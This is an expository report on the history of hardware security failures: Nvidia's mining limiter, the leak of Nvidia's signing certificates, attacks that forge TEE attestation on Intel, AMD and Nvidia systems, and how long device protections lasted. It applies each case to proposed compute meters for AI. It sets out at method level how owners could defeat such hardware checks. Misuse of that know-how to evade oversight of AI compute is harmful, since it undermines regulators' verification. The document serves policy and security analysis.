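Miners earned Ethereum by running a hash function repeatedly. Graphics cards do this well, so miners were competing with gamers for them. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced Nvidia's response on 18 February. The driver, the program through which an operating system controls the card, would look for "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate (the number of hashes computed per second) by around 50 percent. Nvidia did not say which attributes. The first card with the limiter, the GeForce RTX 3060,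 went on sale on 25 February.

In the same announcement, Nvidia also introduced a separate line of mining processors, which had no display outputs and so were no use to gamers. The company did not slow down cards that people already owned, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. Owners of the earlier RTX 3080 could update their drivers and keep mining at full speed.

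Nvidia designed the limiter to detect only Ethereum's mining algorithm, so it did not slow others. TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* describes a card that seemed to be mining Ethereum at 45 million hashes per second. It adds that the card was apparently running Octopus, an algorithm for a different currency. If so, nobody had cracked the limiter.

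A compute meter that counts clock cycles would avoid this problem, because it treats all work alike. A rule that restricted only some AI work, such as training, would bring the problem back, because the chip would have to recognise that work and the owner would have a reason to disguise it.

### The handshake and the driver that undid it

The limit was in the driver, and Nvidia said owners could not avoid it by switching to another driver. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quotes the company's first statement that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter". Nvidia then narrowed this, saying that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver. It described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS (its firmware). Nvidia also said that going back to an older driver would not restore the card's mining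 speed, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*.

These statements did not explain how the handshake worked. The term usually means an exchange in which each side checks that the other is genuine, so the card may have been able to reject an altered driver.

The limiter failed publicly on 15 March 2021. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021), published the next day, says that PC Watch was probably the first site to confirm the failure and that its method involved a modified driver and BIOS. Two German sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found a simpler method. According to TechPowerUp, each confirmed that Nvidia's 470.05 driver restored the RTX 3060's full mining speed.

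In a statement printed in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*, Nvidia said a driver for developers had "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which removed the mining limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies.

TechPowerUp concluded that the limiter had been "purely driver based" and that Nvidia had exaggerated what the handshake did. The evidence also fits a handshake that worked as designed, since the developer driver was a genuine Nvidia product and would have passed a check for genuine drivers. Either way, the limit held only as long as every driver Nvidia released enforced it.

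The same mistake could defeat a compute meter. Engineers often test hardware with internal software that switches restrictions off. If the vendor signed a version of its firmware with the meter disabled, and a copy leaked, secure boot would accept it on every chip that trusts the vendor's key. Ermolov suspects that Intel has a signed debugging module with comparable powers over the Management Engine.

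Nvidia later restored the limiter with driver 466.27, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. That number is lower than the faulty driver's, 470.05, so rollback protection based on these numbers would have accepted the faulty driver and refused the corrected one. Intel's separate security version number avoids this problem.

The public break came on 15 March, 18 days after the card's release. It resulted from Nvidia's own error, so the 18 days are weak evidence of how long the handshake would have withstood a skilled attacker. Programmers outside Nvidia later found partial ways around the limiter and eventually a complete one.

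### What Lapsus$ took and what it wanted

Threatpost dates the intrusion to 23 February 2022, almost exactly a year after the limiter's launch. Lapsus$ claimed responsibility on 26 February and said it had copied more than a terabyte of data, according to ITPro's *Hacking group leaks Nvidia data following alleged ransomware attack*. It then published what it called part one, which apparently contained source code and confidential data about Nvidia's GPU drivers.

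The main official account of Lapsus$ is the *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts. The report leaves many victims unnamed, but its footnotes show that the "technology company" in the passages about a mining limit and stolen certificates is Nvidia.

Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mostly in Britain and Brazil, and some were teenagers. The Board found no sign that a government was behind it. The group and others like it bought stolen passwords, tricked help-desk staff and bribed insiders. Lapsus$ advertised payments of up to $20,000 a week for access to telephone companies. Once inside a network, these groups often found passwords and access keys that employees had left in spreadsheets, chat messages or scripts. Security researchers did not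 see them use any previously unknown software flaws.

The amounts of data in different accounts vary because they describe different things:

- Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen about 1 terabyte.
- It released about 150 gigabytes, according to the Board.
- The two certificates were in a release of 20 gigabytes, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*.

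The thieves also took the email addresses and password hashes of roughly 71,300 employees. Arghire, a SecurityWeek correspondent, attributes that figure to the monitoring site Have I Been Pwned. The thieves worked out many of the passwords from the hashes and gave them to other hackers.

Lapsus$ threatened to publish Nvidia's confidential data unless the company issued an update that removed the mining limit. Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security* says the demand covered the whole RTX 30 series. The group also wanted Nvidia to make its drivers open source by 4 March, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*.

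When the extortion failed, Lapsus$ offered to sell a way around the limiter for $1 million and a share of the buyer's proceeds. The Board could not establish whether anyone paid. It does not describe a test of the bypass, so the offer is weak evidence that Lapsus$ had a working one.

Meeting the first demand would have required no stolen key, because Nvidia would have signed the update itself and every card would have accepted it as genuine. The maker of a compute meter could face similar pressure from criminals, large customers or its own government, and secure boot would accept the signed update whether the vendor issued it willingly or under threat.

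### Why expired certificates still worked

A code-signing certificate links a publisher's name to a public key. The certificate itself is public, since the publisher attaches a copy to the files it signs. The theft was dangerous because it included the matching private keys, which let anyone who had them sign new files in Nvidia's name.

VeriSign, a company that checked publishers' identities, issued both of Nvidia's certificates. According to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware*, one was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018. Both had therefore expired years before the theft.

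An operating system cannot reject every file whose certificate has expired, because a driver from 2013 may still be the only one for an old device. To solve this, a trusted service can timestamp the publisher's signature, and the system accepts the signature if the certificate was valid at that time. ITPro reports that Windows required timestamps for certificates issued after 29 July 2015 but exempted older ones.

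That date came from a change in how Microsoft controlled drivers that run in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A malicious kernel driver can do almost anything on a computer, including turning off security software. Windows had long accepted drivers that publishers signed themselves with certificates from approved companies. Microsoft (2015) announced that, from Windows 10 onwards, new kernel drivers would need Microsoft's own signature. One reason was that publishers' signing keys could be lost or stolen, as Nvidia's were seven years later.

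Windows did not enforce the new rule at first. Microsoft (2016) began doing so with version 1607 of Windows 10, but kept three exceptions so that existing hardware would go on working. Windows would still accept a driver signed by its publisher if any of these was true:

1. The publisher's certificate dated from before 29 July 2015.
2. The computer had been upgraded from an earlier version of Windows.
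3. Secure Boot, the PC's own version of the chain of signature checks, was off.

The first condition depends on when a certificate was issued, and the certificate from 2011 clearly met it. The second certificate became valid in 2015, so it may fall on either side of the 29 July cut-off. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) suggests that this certificate did not meet the condition because it expired after the cut-off, but Microsoft's rule does not depend on the expiry date. The certificate's date made no difference under the other two exceptions.

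Another report, *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse*, says that newer versions of Windows 10 required drivers to have extended-validation certificates, which involve stricter identity checks, and that Nvidia's certificates were not of this type. This seems to confuse two rules. Microsoft required such a certificate from anyone submitting a driver for its signature, but wrote in 2016 that Windows itself did not require one for drivers.

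Microsoft's *Deprecation of Software Publisher Certificates, Commercial Release Certificates, and Commercial Test Certificates* states that most of the certificates supporting the old system expired in July 2021 and that publishers could no longer use it to sign new kernel drivers. Windows evidently did not enforce this everywhere. Venafi reports that Bill Demirkapi, a security researcher at Zoom, wrote on 3 March 2022 that "Windows still allows them to be used for driver signing purposes".

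### What criminals signed

Signed malware appeared within hours of Demirkapi's warning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. By 5 March, another researcher, Florian Roth, had published searches that helped others find it on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking.

*Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates* (Dissent, 2022) relays a list of malware found using the certificates. The list includes backdoors, remote-control programs, Mimikatz (which extracts stored passwords), and components of Cobalt Strike (a commercial tool for testing a company's defences that criminals often misuse). Threatpost adds that one of the files was a Windows driver.

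Most of these were ordinary programs, which Windows can run without a signature. Nvidia's signature mainly made them look legitimate, which might get them past a user or a security product. Only a driver needed the signature to load. A file's presence on VirusTotal also does not prove that anyone used it against a victim, since researchers could have signed samples as a test.

CrowdStrike's *Scattered Spider attempts to avoid detection*, from January 2023, gives better evidence of real attacks. It describes intruders who tried to disable the security software on a customer's computers. CrowdStrike found several versions of their malicious driver, signed with certificates that included one stolen from Nvidia. Criminals therefore still thought that certificate worth using nearly a year after the leak. CrowdStrike says its product stopped the attack.

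### Four years to withdraw trust

Companies could protect themselves early on by writing their own rules for which drivers Windows should load, according to ITPro. But Nvidia had also signed genuine drivers with the stolen certificates, so a rule blocking everything signed with them could stop older graphics cards from working.

The general remedy should have been revocation, in which the authority that issued a certificate declares it invalid and computers stop accepting it. But *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* notes that some of Windows' security checks ignored revocation, including the one for drivers. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* describes a malicious driver signed with a leaked Nvidia certificate, and says that the certificate has since been revoked and that Windows reports an error for such a driver. The two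 accounts may differ because they describe Windows at different times. Sophos also points out that revocation begins only when someone notices the malware and tells Microsoft.

Waxman (2026), in *Advancing Windows driver security*, announced that Microsoft's April 2026 update would end default trust in kernel drivers signed under the old system, except those on a list of reputable drivers. He gave the theft of publishers' keys as one reason. The change covers recent versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025.

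Even this change takes effect gradually. Each computer first spends at least 100 hours of use in an evaluation period, during which Windows records the drivers it would have blocked but still loads them. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* says the period restarts whenever such a driver appears. A computer that regularly loads a malicious driver with an old signature could therefore stay in evaluation indefinitely. The policy also covers only kernel drivers, so it doesn't block ordinary programs signed in Nvidia's name.

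Getting this far took four years, even though Microsoft controlled the operating system and nearly all the computers' owners would have wanted the malware blocked.

### Why a stolen firmware key would be worse

A GPU's boot ROM accepts only firmware signed with the vendor's firmware signing key. It doesn't check code-signing certificates, so a stolen certificate helps people who want to pass off software as the vendor's, but not people who want to run modified firmware on the GPU, who would need the firmware key.

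| | Stolen code-signing certificate | Stolen firmware signing key |
|---|---|---|
| What checks the signature | Windows, on the main processor | The boot ROM or earlier firmware, inside the chip |
| What a thief can sign | Programs and drivers that appear to come from the vendor | Firmware that the chip runs as the vendor's own |
| Who is the likely victim | The computer's owner | Anyone relying on the chip to restrain its owner |
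| Who can withdraw trust | Microsoft, the issuing authority or the computer's administrator | The vendor, if the chip can drop the old key |
| Effect on a compute meter | Little, unless the meter trusts the driver | The owner can report any count |

A determined owner already controls the operating system, so they would gain almost nothing from Nvidia's stolen certificates. They can turn off Secure Boot, after which Windows accepts drivers signed under the old system, or they can use a different operating system. That control is a good reason to keep a compute meter out of the driver. Nvidia's limiter depended on driver code and failed when the driver changed, without anyone stealing a key.

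A stolen firmware signing key, by contrast, would let that owner falsify the count on every accelerator that accepts the key. The theft would also be harder to discover. The misuse of Nvidia's certificates came to light because some malware victims send samples to researchers. An owner who runs false firmware on their own machines has no reason to share it, and without a sample, the vendor might not learn that it needed to replace the key.

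### Whether firmware signing keys leaked

The published accounts of the theft do not establish that any firmware signing key leaked. The Board lists proprietary information and the two certificates as taken by Lapsus$. Press reports add source code and employees' credentials, and Threatpost says the stolen data reportedly included information on hardware schematics, firmware and drivers. Information about firmware need not include the key that signs it, but it could help someone look for flaws, as leaked source code helped the researchers who glitched the Tegra X2.

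Lapsus$'s demands are only weak evidence of whether it held the firmware signing key. They might suggest that it did not, because a group with the key would not have needed Nvidia's help to alter the cards' firmware. But Lapsus$ also claimed to have its own bypass, and the accounts do not describe how that worked. The Falcon signing keys that researchers had already recovered from a Tegra chip are unrelated to the Windows certificates.

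The lack of a report also doesn't prove that the keys were safe. If Lapsus$ really took a terabyte, it did not publish about 85 percent of it. A firmware signing key in that remainder would be worth more to a buyer if nobody else knew about it.

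## Forged attestation on server processors and GPUs, 2024 to 2026

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes extracting a device key from a fully updated Intel server with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The researchers used the key to sign attestations for unprotected software, and they passed Nvidia's attestation check with a report from a GPU in a different computer.

TEE.fail, made public in October 2025, is one of several attacks since 2024 on the protections that server attestation is meant to verify. Some involve AMD's security coprocessor, as the 2019 theft of SEV device keys did, but most bypass it through the memory or the main processor.

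### How a remote party comes to trust a server

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the rest of the machine, including its administrator, should not be able to read or alter. Intel's SGX protects a single program. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, the current version of SEV, protect a whole virtual machine. Before sending secrets, a cloud customer asks for an attestation, which is a signed report on the machine's state. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, this report contains measurements of the bootloader, the firmware and the hardware configuration. Either a software TPM or a dedicated hardware module signs it, depending on the technology.

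On an Intel server, trust passes down a chain of keys:

1. Each processor has a device key that Intel certifies, called the Provisioning Certification Key.
2. An Intel program that holds this key uses it to certify a second key, the attestation key.
3. Another Intel program signs the report with the attestation key.

The customer checks the signatures back to Intel and looks up whether the machine has the latest security updates. SGX and TDX both depend on the program that signs with the Provisioning Certification Key, so an attacker who steals one of these keys can forge reports for either. That program runs on the main processor and keeps its data in encrypted main memory. On AMD servers, the PSP signs the reports itself with the versioned device key described earlier.

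A GPU cannot complete this process alone. According to Intel's documentation for its attestation service, the protected virtual machine on the main processor supplies the measurements and attestations needed to establish trust in the GPU. Gu and colleagues write that anyone who compromises this virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too.

A compute meter's records would depend on the same kind of attestation chain. The chain identifies the key that signed a record, but it doesn't prove that the key was still inside the chip at the time.

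### Attacks by route, access and repair

Four of the attacks below work on the memory modules or their connection to the processor. Three of those use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. DDR4 and DDR5 are the two latest generations of server memory.

| Attack | Route | Access and reported cost | Processors | Can firmware repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
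| BadRAM (2024) | Memory | Memory module, or software in some cases; low cost | AMD servers with SEV-SNP | Partly, with a check at start-up |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Memory | Interposer, about $50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | No |
| WireTap (2025) | Memory | Interposer, under $1,000 | Intel third-generation Xeon | No |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Memory | Interposer, under $1,000 | Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | No |
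| EntrySign (2025) | Microcode | Control of the host's software | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Yes |
| RMPocalypse (2025) | Coprocessor's start-up work | Control of the host's software | AMD servers with SEV-SNP | Yes |
| StackWarp (2026) | Main processor | Control of the host's software | AMD Zen series | Yes |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | Coprocessor | Control of the host's software and firmware storage | AMD Milan | No |

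The owner of a server has all the kinds of access in the table, so the last column matters more than the third.

### Why server memory became easier to attack

A TEE encrypts its data before sending it to the memory modules. Write *x* for the data, *a* for its address and *k* for the encryption key. On current servers the module receives

*c* = *E*ₖ(*a*, *x*)

so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext *c*. The earlier version of SGX, on PCs, also used a number *n* that changed with every write:

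*c* = *E*ₖ(*a*, *n*, *x*)

The same data therefore looked different each time, and the processor could detect altered or replayed memory. But that design could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up these guarantees on servers to protect up to a terabyte.

Under the simpler scheme, an attacker who watches the memory traffic can tell when a value recurs, and one who puts an old ciphertext back at its old address can make the processor accept it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this repetition as a major cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Correcting it would require a new encryption engine inside the processor, which *TEE Anchor* describes as unrealistic to wait for.

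### Memory modules that misreport themselves

When a computer starts, a small chip on each memory module reports the module's size. BadRAM exploits the fact that the processor accepts this figure without checking it. The attacker reprograms the chip to report twice the module's real capacity. Some pairs of addresses then lead to the same physical memory, and the processor may protect one address in a pair but not the other.

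The abstract of the talk *When Memory Lies* describes the BadRAM attack on common DDR4 and DDR5 memory modules. On SEV-SNP, the attack let an attacker corrupt a protected virtual machine's memory or restore an old copy of it. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) point out in *BadRAM* that a cloud provider could easily carry out the attack, even though TEEs are marketed as keeping the provider out. Shen and Qin note that some versions need only software. AMD and Intel responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses at start-up.

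Battering RAM defeats that check. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, including some of the BadRAM team, built an interposer that behaves normally while the computer starts and creates the duplicate addresses afterwards. Intel acknowledges that the attack lets an attacker read and write any SGX-protected memory and can expose SGX attestation keys.

The start-up check failed because the owner could control when the hardware malfunctioned. An owner can defeat any compute meter's test in the same way if the test runs only once, at a predictable time.

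### WireTap and TEE.fail

In WireTap, which researchers disclosed on 30 September 2025, an interposer records encrypted traffic without altering it, and the attacker builds a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to known values. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the team obtained an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes. Intel's verification library accepted the reports they forged with the key. The researchers used one forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its data private, and received a secret the network uses to protect that data.

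The same group then extended the method to DDR5 and TDX. Earlier work had estimated that equipment for tapping memory cost around $170,000, which made the attack seem out of reach for most people. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts, using tweezers, a simple soldering iron and outdated measuring equipment. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a server's owner already has.

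On a machine with Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status, the researchers recorded the traffic while Intel's program made a single signature, and recovered the Provisioning Certification Key from the repeated values. With this key, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they chose on any processor. Intel told them that a microcode update could not fix the encryption engine in existing processors.

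The result for AMD was narrower. The researchers recovered a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but they do not report taking the device key that AMD uses for attestation. AMD had added a feature to its Zen 5 servers that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but it does not stop someone from tapping the wires.

The different designs probably explain this. Intel's signing program stores its data in main memory, where an interposer can observe it, while AMD's PSP, which signs reports, has its own memory inside the chip. A meter that signed its records inside a coprocessor and never put its key in external memory should resist this attack, but it would still be exposed to attacks on the coprocessor.

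The bibliography of *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail in the proceedings of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference. Intel and AMD have confirmed the main result of TEE.fail and dispute only whether they promised to protect against the attack.

### Forged microcode and other flaws in AMD's main processors

Google researchers disclosed EntrySign in March 2025. It concerns microcode, which AMD sends out in signed patches. A patch comes with a public key, and the processor compares a fingerprint of that key with the value it expects before using the key to check the signature. If *N* is AMD's public key and *F* the fingerprint function, an attacker needs a different key *N*′ for which

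*F*(*N*′) = *F*(*N*)

A good hash function makes it infeasible to create another public key that passes the processor's check. *Breaking the Root of Trust* (Bryant, 2026) explains that AMD instead used a function that is safe only while a certain key stays secret. Every processor shared that key, and on Zen 1 to Zen 4 it was an example key from a NIST publication. Researchers could therefore make public keys that passed the check and sign microcode that the processor accepted as AMD's.

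EntrySign lets an attacker forge microcode for the main processor. This does not by itself produce an attestation key, but it makes even a genuine report about a protected virtual machine unreliable, because the attacker can change how the cores running it execute instructions. According to Shen and Qin, AMD issued updates and raised the version numbers that appear in attestations. Device keys depend on the version, so a verifier should be able to detect an owner who stays on the old one.

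Three later attacks also let a host tamper with a virtual machine that SEV-SNP was supposed to protect:

- RMPocalypse exploits a gap during start-up. SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each piece of memory, and the host could write to the table while the PSP was setting it up.
- Fabricked, from 2026, changes how data travels inside the chip during start-up, so that it avoids SEV-SNP's protections.
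- StackWarp lets the host alter the value that tells a virtual machine's program where its working data is, and so take control of the program.

Benedict Schlüter and Shweta Shinde of ETH Zurich published RMPocalypse in October 2025. It is partly a coprocessor attack, because the error arises between the PSP and the x86 cores, but it does not give the attacker control of the PSP.

Bryant works for Intel, so his choice of AMD flaws is not neutral. He writes that outsiders have found no such breaks of confidential computing or cryptographic boundaries on Intel's latest platforms. This is defensible only if physical attacks are excluded, because TEE.fail used one to forge Intel attestations, and Intel lists Xeon 6 among the processors the work covers.

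### AMD's root seed without opening the server

In 2021 the Berlin team needed voltage glitching to get the root seed of an AMD Milan processor. In 2026 Shen and Qin got it with software alone by combining two flaws, which they call MilanLaunchy and BadFuse.

The first flaw is in how the boot ROM handles encrypted firmware. AMD's signature covered the encrypted file, but the chip ran the decrypted result. Someone who could change the decryption key could therefore change the program without invalidating the signature. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 with few details. It couldn't correct the ROM, so it stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the version number. Milan still accepts the old release, but an intruder who reinstalls it receives only that release's keys. Shen and Qin agree that this was an effective defence as long as the root seed stayed secret.

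The second flaw removed that condition. Milan stops later firmware from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but not from writing to the fuse area. The researchers found two ways to use this write access to learn the seed. In one, they make the chip accept their public key in place of AMD's, then label their firmware with the highest version, as the Berlin team did. With either method, they could forge a report for any firmware version.

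AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which uses a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. That reply is inadequate because Milan cannot reject the old firmware, so an owner can bring back the disclosed flaw whenever they want to use BadFuse. A verifier's only safe response is to stop relying on Milan's attestations, or to rely on something other than the chip for each machine.

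The attack also makes it easier to cheat on many machines. The researchers installed their firmware through the server's own management controller, which administrators normally use over a network, so nobody had to open the case. The owner of a large data centre could in principle automate this. However, both methods burn fuses irreversibly, so an inspector with a trustworthy way to read the fuse area might find the change.

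Shen and Qin tested only Milan processors. AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first step of the attack. Shen and Qin do not claim to have reached the seed on those chips.

### What TEE.fail showed about Nvidia's attestation

TEE.fail got past Nvidia's GPU attestation without breaking a GPU's key. Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running programs in TDX virtual machines. They had already forged the TDX part of the attestation. For the GPU part, they presented a report from an Nvidia GPU in another computer, and it passed as if the GPU were their own. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, then passed Nvidia's check while running with no TEE protection.

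A genuine GPU signed the GPU report, but the binding between that GPU and the host failed. The verifier could conclude that an Nvidia GPU somewhere was in a good state, but not that it was attached to the computer that submitted the report. Fresh random data from the verifier would not fix this, because the host can forward the data to the distant GPU and return its response.

Normally the protected virtual machine provides the binding by checking the GPU's report and agreeing on encryption keys directly with the GPU. An attacker who can forge the processor's attestation can replace the virtual machine with ordinary software and make any claim about the GPU.

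A 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, describes a combined attestation for an Intel virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The verifier would check that the parts are cryptographically bound before releasing any secrets. This should help verifiers who now check two separate reports, but it would probably not stop an owner with a stolen Intel key, because the virtual machine's half of the evidence still depends on that key.

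For a compute meter, this result is a reason not to rely on the host to attest for the GPU. If each GPU signs its own count, a record forwarded from another computer still contains the right count for the GPU that signed it, though the verifier may be wrong about where that GPU is and what it was working on. If the host processor collects and signs the counts, an owner with a stolen host key can invent them.

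The memory attacks are also hard to repeat on the GPU itself. An H100's main memory is in the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package to probe the connections is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

### What outsiders could learn about Nvidia's GPU protections

Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, tried to examine the GPU side directly, using H100s in a server with AMD processors. Nvidia publishes the source code for its kernel driver and attestation tools, so the researchers could modify these and watch what passed between the driver and the GPU. They could not do this with the GPU's internal firmware or with CUDA, the software through which programs give the GPU work, because Nvidia distributes both only in compiled form.

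The researchers first tested the barrier that should keep the host out of the GPU's control registers. They read all roughly 4.2 million fields in the register area, with confidential computing off and then on. With it on, 99.78 percent of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia leaves some registers open for managing the GPU and doesn't document what most of them do, so the researchers could not tell whether any of the 1,042 was dangerous.

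They then traced six paths by which data moves between the protected virtual machine and the GPU:

| Path | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | The contents are encrypted, but the host can read and change information about the queue |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The time a transfer takes may reveal its size |
| Reports of memory errors | The host can see a pointer into the buffer that holds them |
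| Memory shared between processor and GPU | Some queue pointers and completion signals are unprotected |
| Erasing of freed memory | Completion signals are unprotected |
| CUDA | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The first finding is the most relevant to metering. The researchers decoded 1,588 types of command and found that an attacker could not alter a command's contents, but might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the queue information. If a meter sent its readings through such a queue, encryption alone would not guarantee that each reading arrived exactly once. The sequence number in each signed record would have to reveal any missing or repeated readings.

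None of the findings let the researchers obtain a GPU key or forge a GPU's report. This is only moderately reassuring, because they worked from outside the chip and did not try to break its boot ROM or extract its device key. Their server also did not support confidential computing across several GPUs, so they tested one at a time, whereas developers train large models on many GPUs together.

Because of Nvidia's secrecy, it is unclear even which processor in the GPU produces the attestation. Nvidia named the Foundation Security Processor in a 2023 talk but SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia moved the function between generations, and say the difference does not affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer who already trusts Nvidia, but a regulator who wanted an independent review of a meter would need to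 know which firmware could reach the signing key.

### Whether "out of scope" is an answer

AMD and Intel both consider the interposer attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP's scope excludes physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms the company's earlier statement of the same position.

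This position makes sense for the usual cloud customer, who distrusts the operator's software and some of its staff but relies on the operator for physical security. Server TEEs are meant to run in data centres, where guards and locked racks should prevent an attacker from installing an interposer.

Nvidia's threat model covers tampering with the traffic between the main processor and the GPU, which requires much the same access as tampering with the memory. But the GPU depends on the main processor's TEE, whose makers exclude memory tampering from their threat models. An attacker can therefore target the memory connection, which no vendor has promised to defend.

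Chuang and colleagues also found that many users rely on TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX for this reason and handles millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without being detected. A determined owner of a compute meter would be in a similar position to such an operator.

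After the disclosures, several such projects began to check where a machine is, or to accept only listed processors in places known to be secure. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure users that a protected virtual machine runs in a data centre. WireTap's researchers recommended that networks require permission to join in addition to a valid attestation.

All these remedies require the hardware to be held by someone the verifier trusts. A compute meter would usually sit in a data centre owned by the company or state it is meant to restrain, so proof of location would show only that the suspected party has the machine. The vendors' exclusion accurately describes what they sell, and it means that they do not guarantee their attestation in this case.

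A regulator could supply the missing physical security with its own guards, seals or inspections, but these would have to be in place from the start. An interposer is visible while it is in the server, but by WireTap's timing the owner needs it there for less than 45 minutes, and the stolen key keeps working after the owner removes the interposer.

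## How long the protections lasted

The protections on some of the devices described so far lasted only a few months, while those on Microsoft's Xbox One lasted more than 12 years. An estimate of how long a compute meter would last therefore depends heavily on which devices are included. For seven processors from the previous sections, all of which researchers broke, the median is about 18 months. Adding four iPhones and two games consoles, two of them still unbroken, raises it to about 38 months.

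### Thirteen devices compared

A product usually has several protections, and they fail at different times. In the table, a device counts as broken when someone first announced that they had run their own code on its security coprocessor, defeated its secure boot or copied a device key. Intervals are measured from calendar month to calendar month.

| Device | First sale | First public break | Months | Access needed | Repair |
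|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel chipsets with Management Engine 11 | August 2015 | November 2017 | 27 | Write access to the flash memory | Firmware, which many owners can reverse |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 | USB port | New silicon |
| AMD Zen 1 processors | March 2017 | March 2018 | 12 | Administrator rights and a BIOS update | Firmware, which owners can reverse on Epyc servers |
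| AMD Epyc, Rome | August 2019 | August 2021 | 24 | Circuit board | New silicon |
| AMD Epyc, Milan | March 2021 | August 2021 | 5 | Circuit board | New silicon |
| Nvidia Tegra X2 | January 2016 | August 2021 | 67 | Circuit board | New silicon |
| Intel Xeon, fourth generation | January 2023 | October 2025 | 33 | Memory slot and operating system | New silicon |
| Xbox One, original model | November 2013 | March 2026 | 148 | Circuit board | New silicon |
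| iPhone X | November 2017 | September 2019 | 22 | USB port | New silicon |
| iPhone XS | September 2018 | June 2026 | 93 | USB port | New silicon |
| iPhone 11 | September 2019 | June 2026 | 81 | USB port | New silicon |
| iPhone 12 | October 2020 | None by June 2026 | 68 so far | – | – |
| Nintendo Switch 2 | June 2025 | None by October 2026 | 16 so far | – | – |

Nine of the eleven breaks required physical access to the hardware, which an owner has. In those nine cases, no firmware update could remove the flaw from devices already sold.

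Several of these dates are debatable. Researchers presented attacks on the Switch in December 2017, which would shorten its interval to 9 months. But its Tegra X1 chip had been on sale in Nvidia's Shield TV since 2015, and counting from then would lengthen the interval to almost three years. Zen 1's break is dated to CTS-Labs' announcement, but researchers did not report the theft of device keys until 2019. The Tegra X2's interval starts at the chip's introduction, so 67 months may be slightly too long.

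The table omits Nvidia's mining limiter, which failed after 18 days, because the limiter depended on a driver and Nvidia disabled it by mistake. It also omits the reported leak of the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys because the evidence is too weak to date a break.

### The Xbox One's 12 years

In March 2026, Markus Gaasedelen showed at the RE//verse security conference how to take over the Xbox One's boot ROM by voltage glitching. His attack, Bliss, needs two glitches in quick succession. One stops the ROM from setting up its memory protection, and the other disturbs a copying operation so that the processor jumps to the attacker's data. According to TechSpot, this was the first public and reproducible defeat of the console's hardware defences.

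TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that numerous attempts failed over more than a decade, so neglect by attackers alone does not explain why the console's protections lasted so long.

The Xbox One's design clearly helped. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* lists error-correcting codes on the instructions the processor fetches, disabled debugging interfaces, and random delays that make a glitch hard to time. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) notes that Gaasedelen could not see what the chip was doing and had to build new measuring tools. Finding the right timing took him between about 100,000 and several million restarts.

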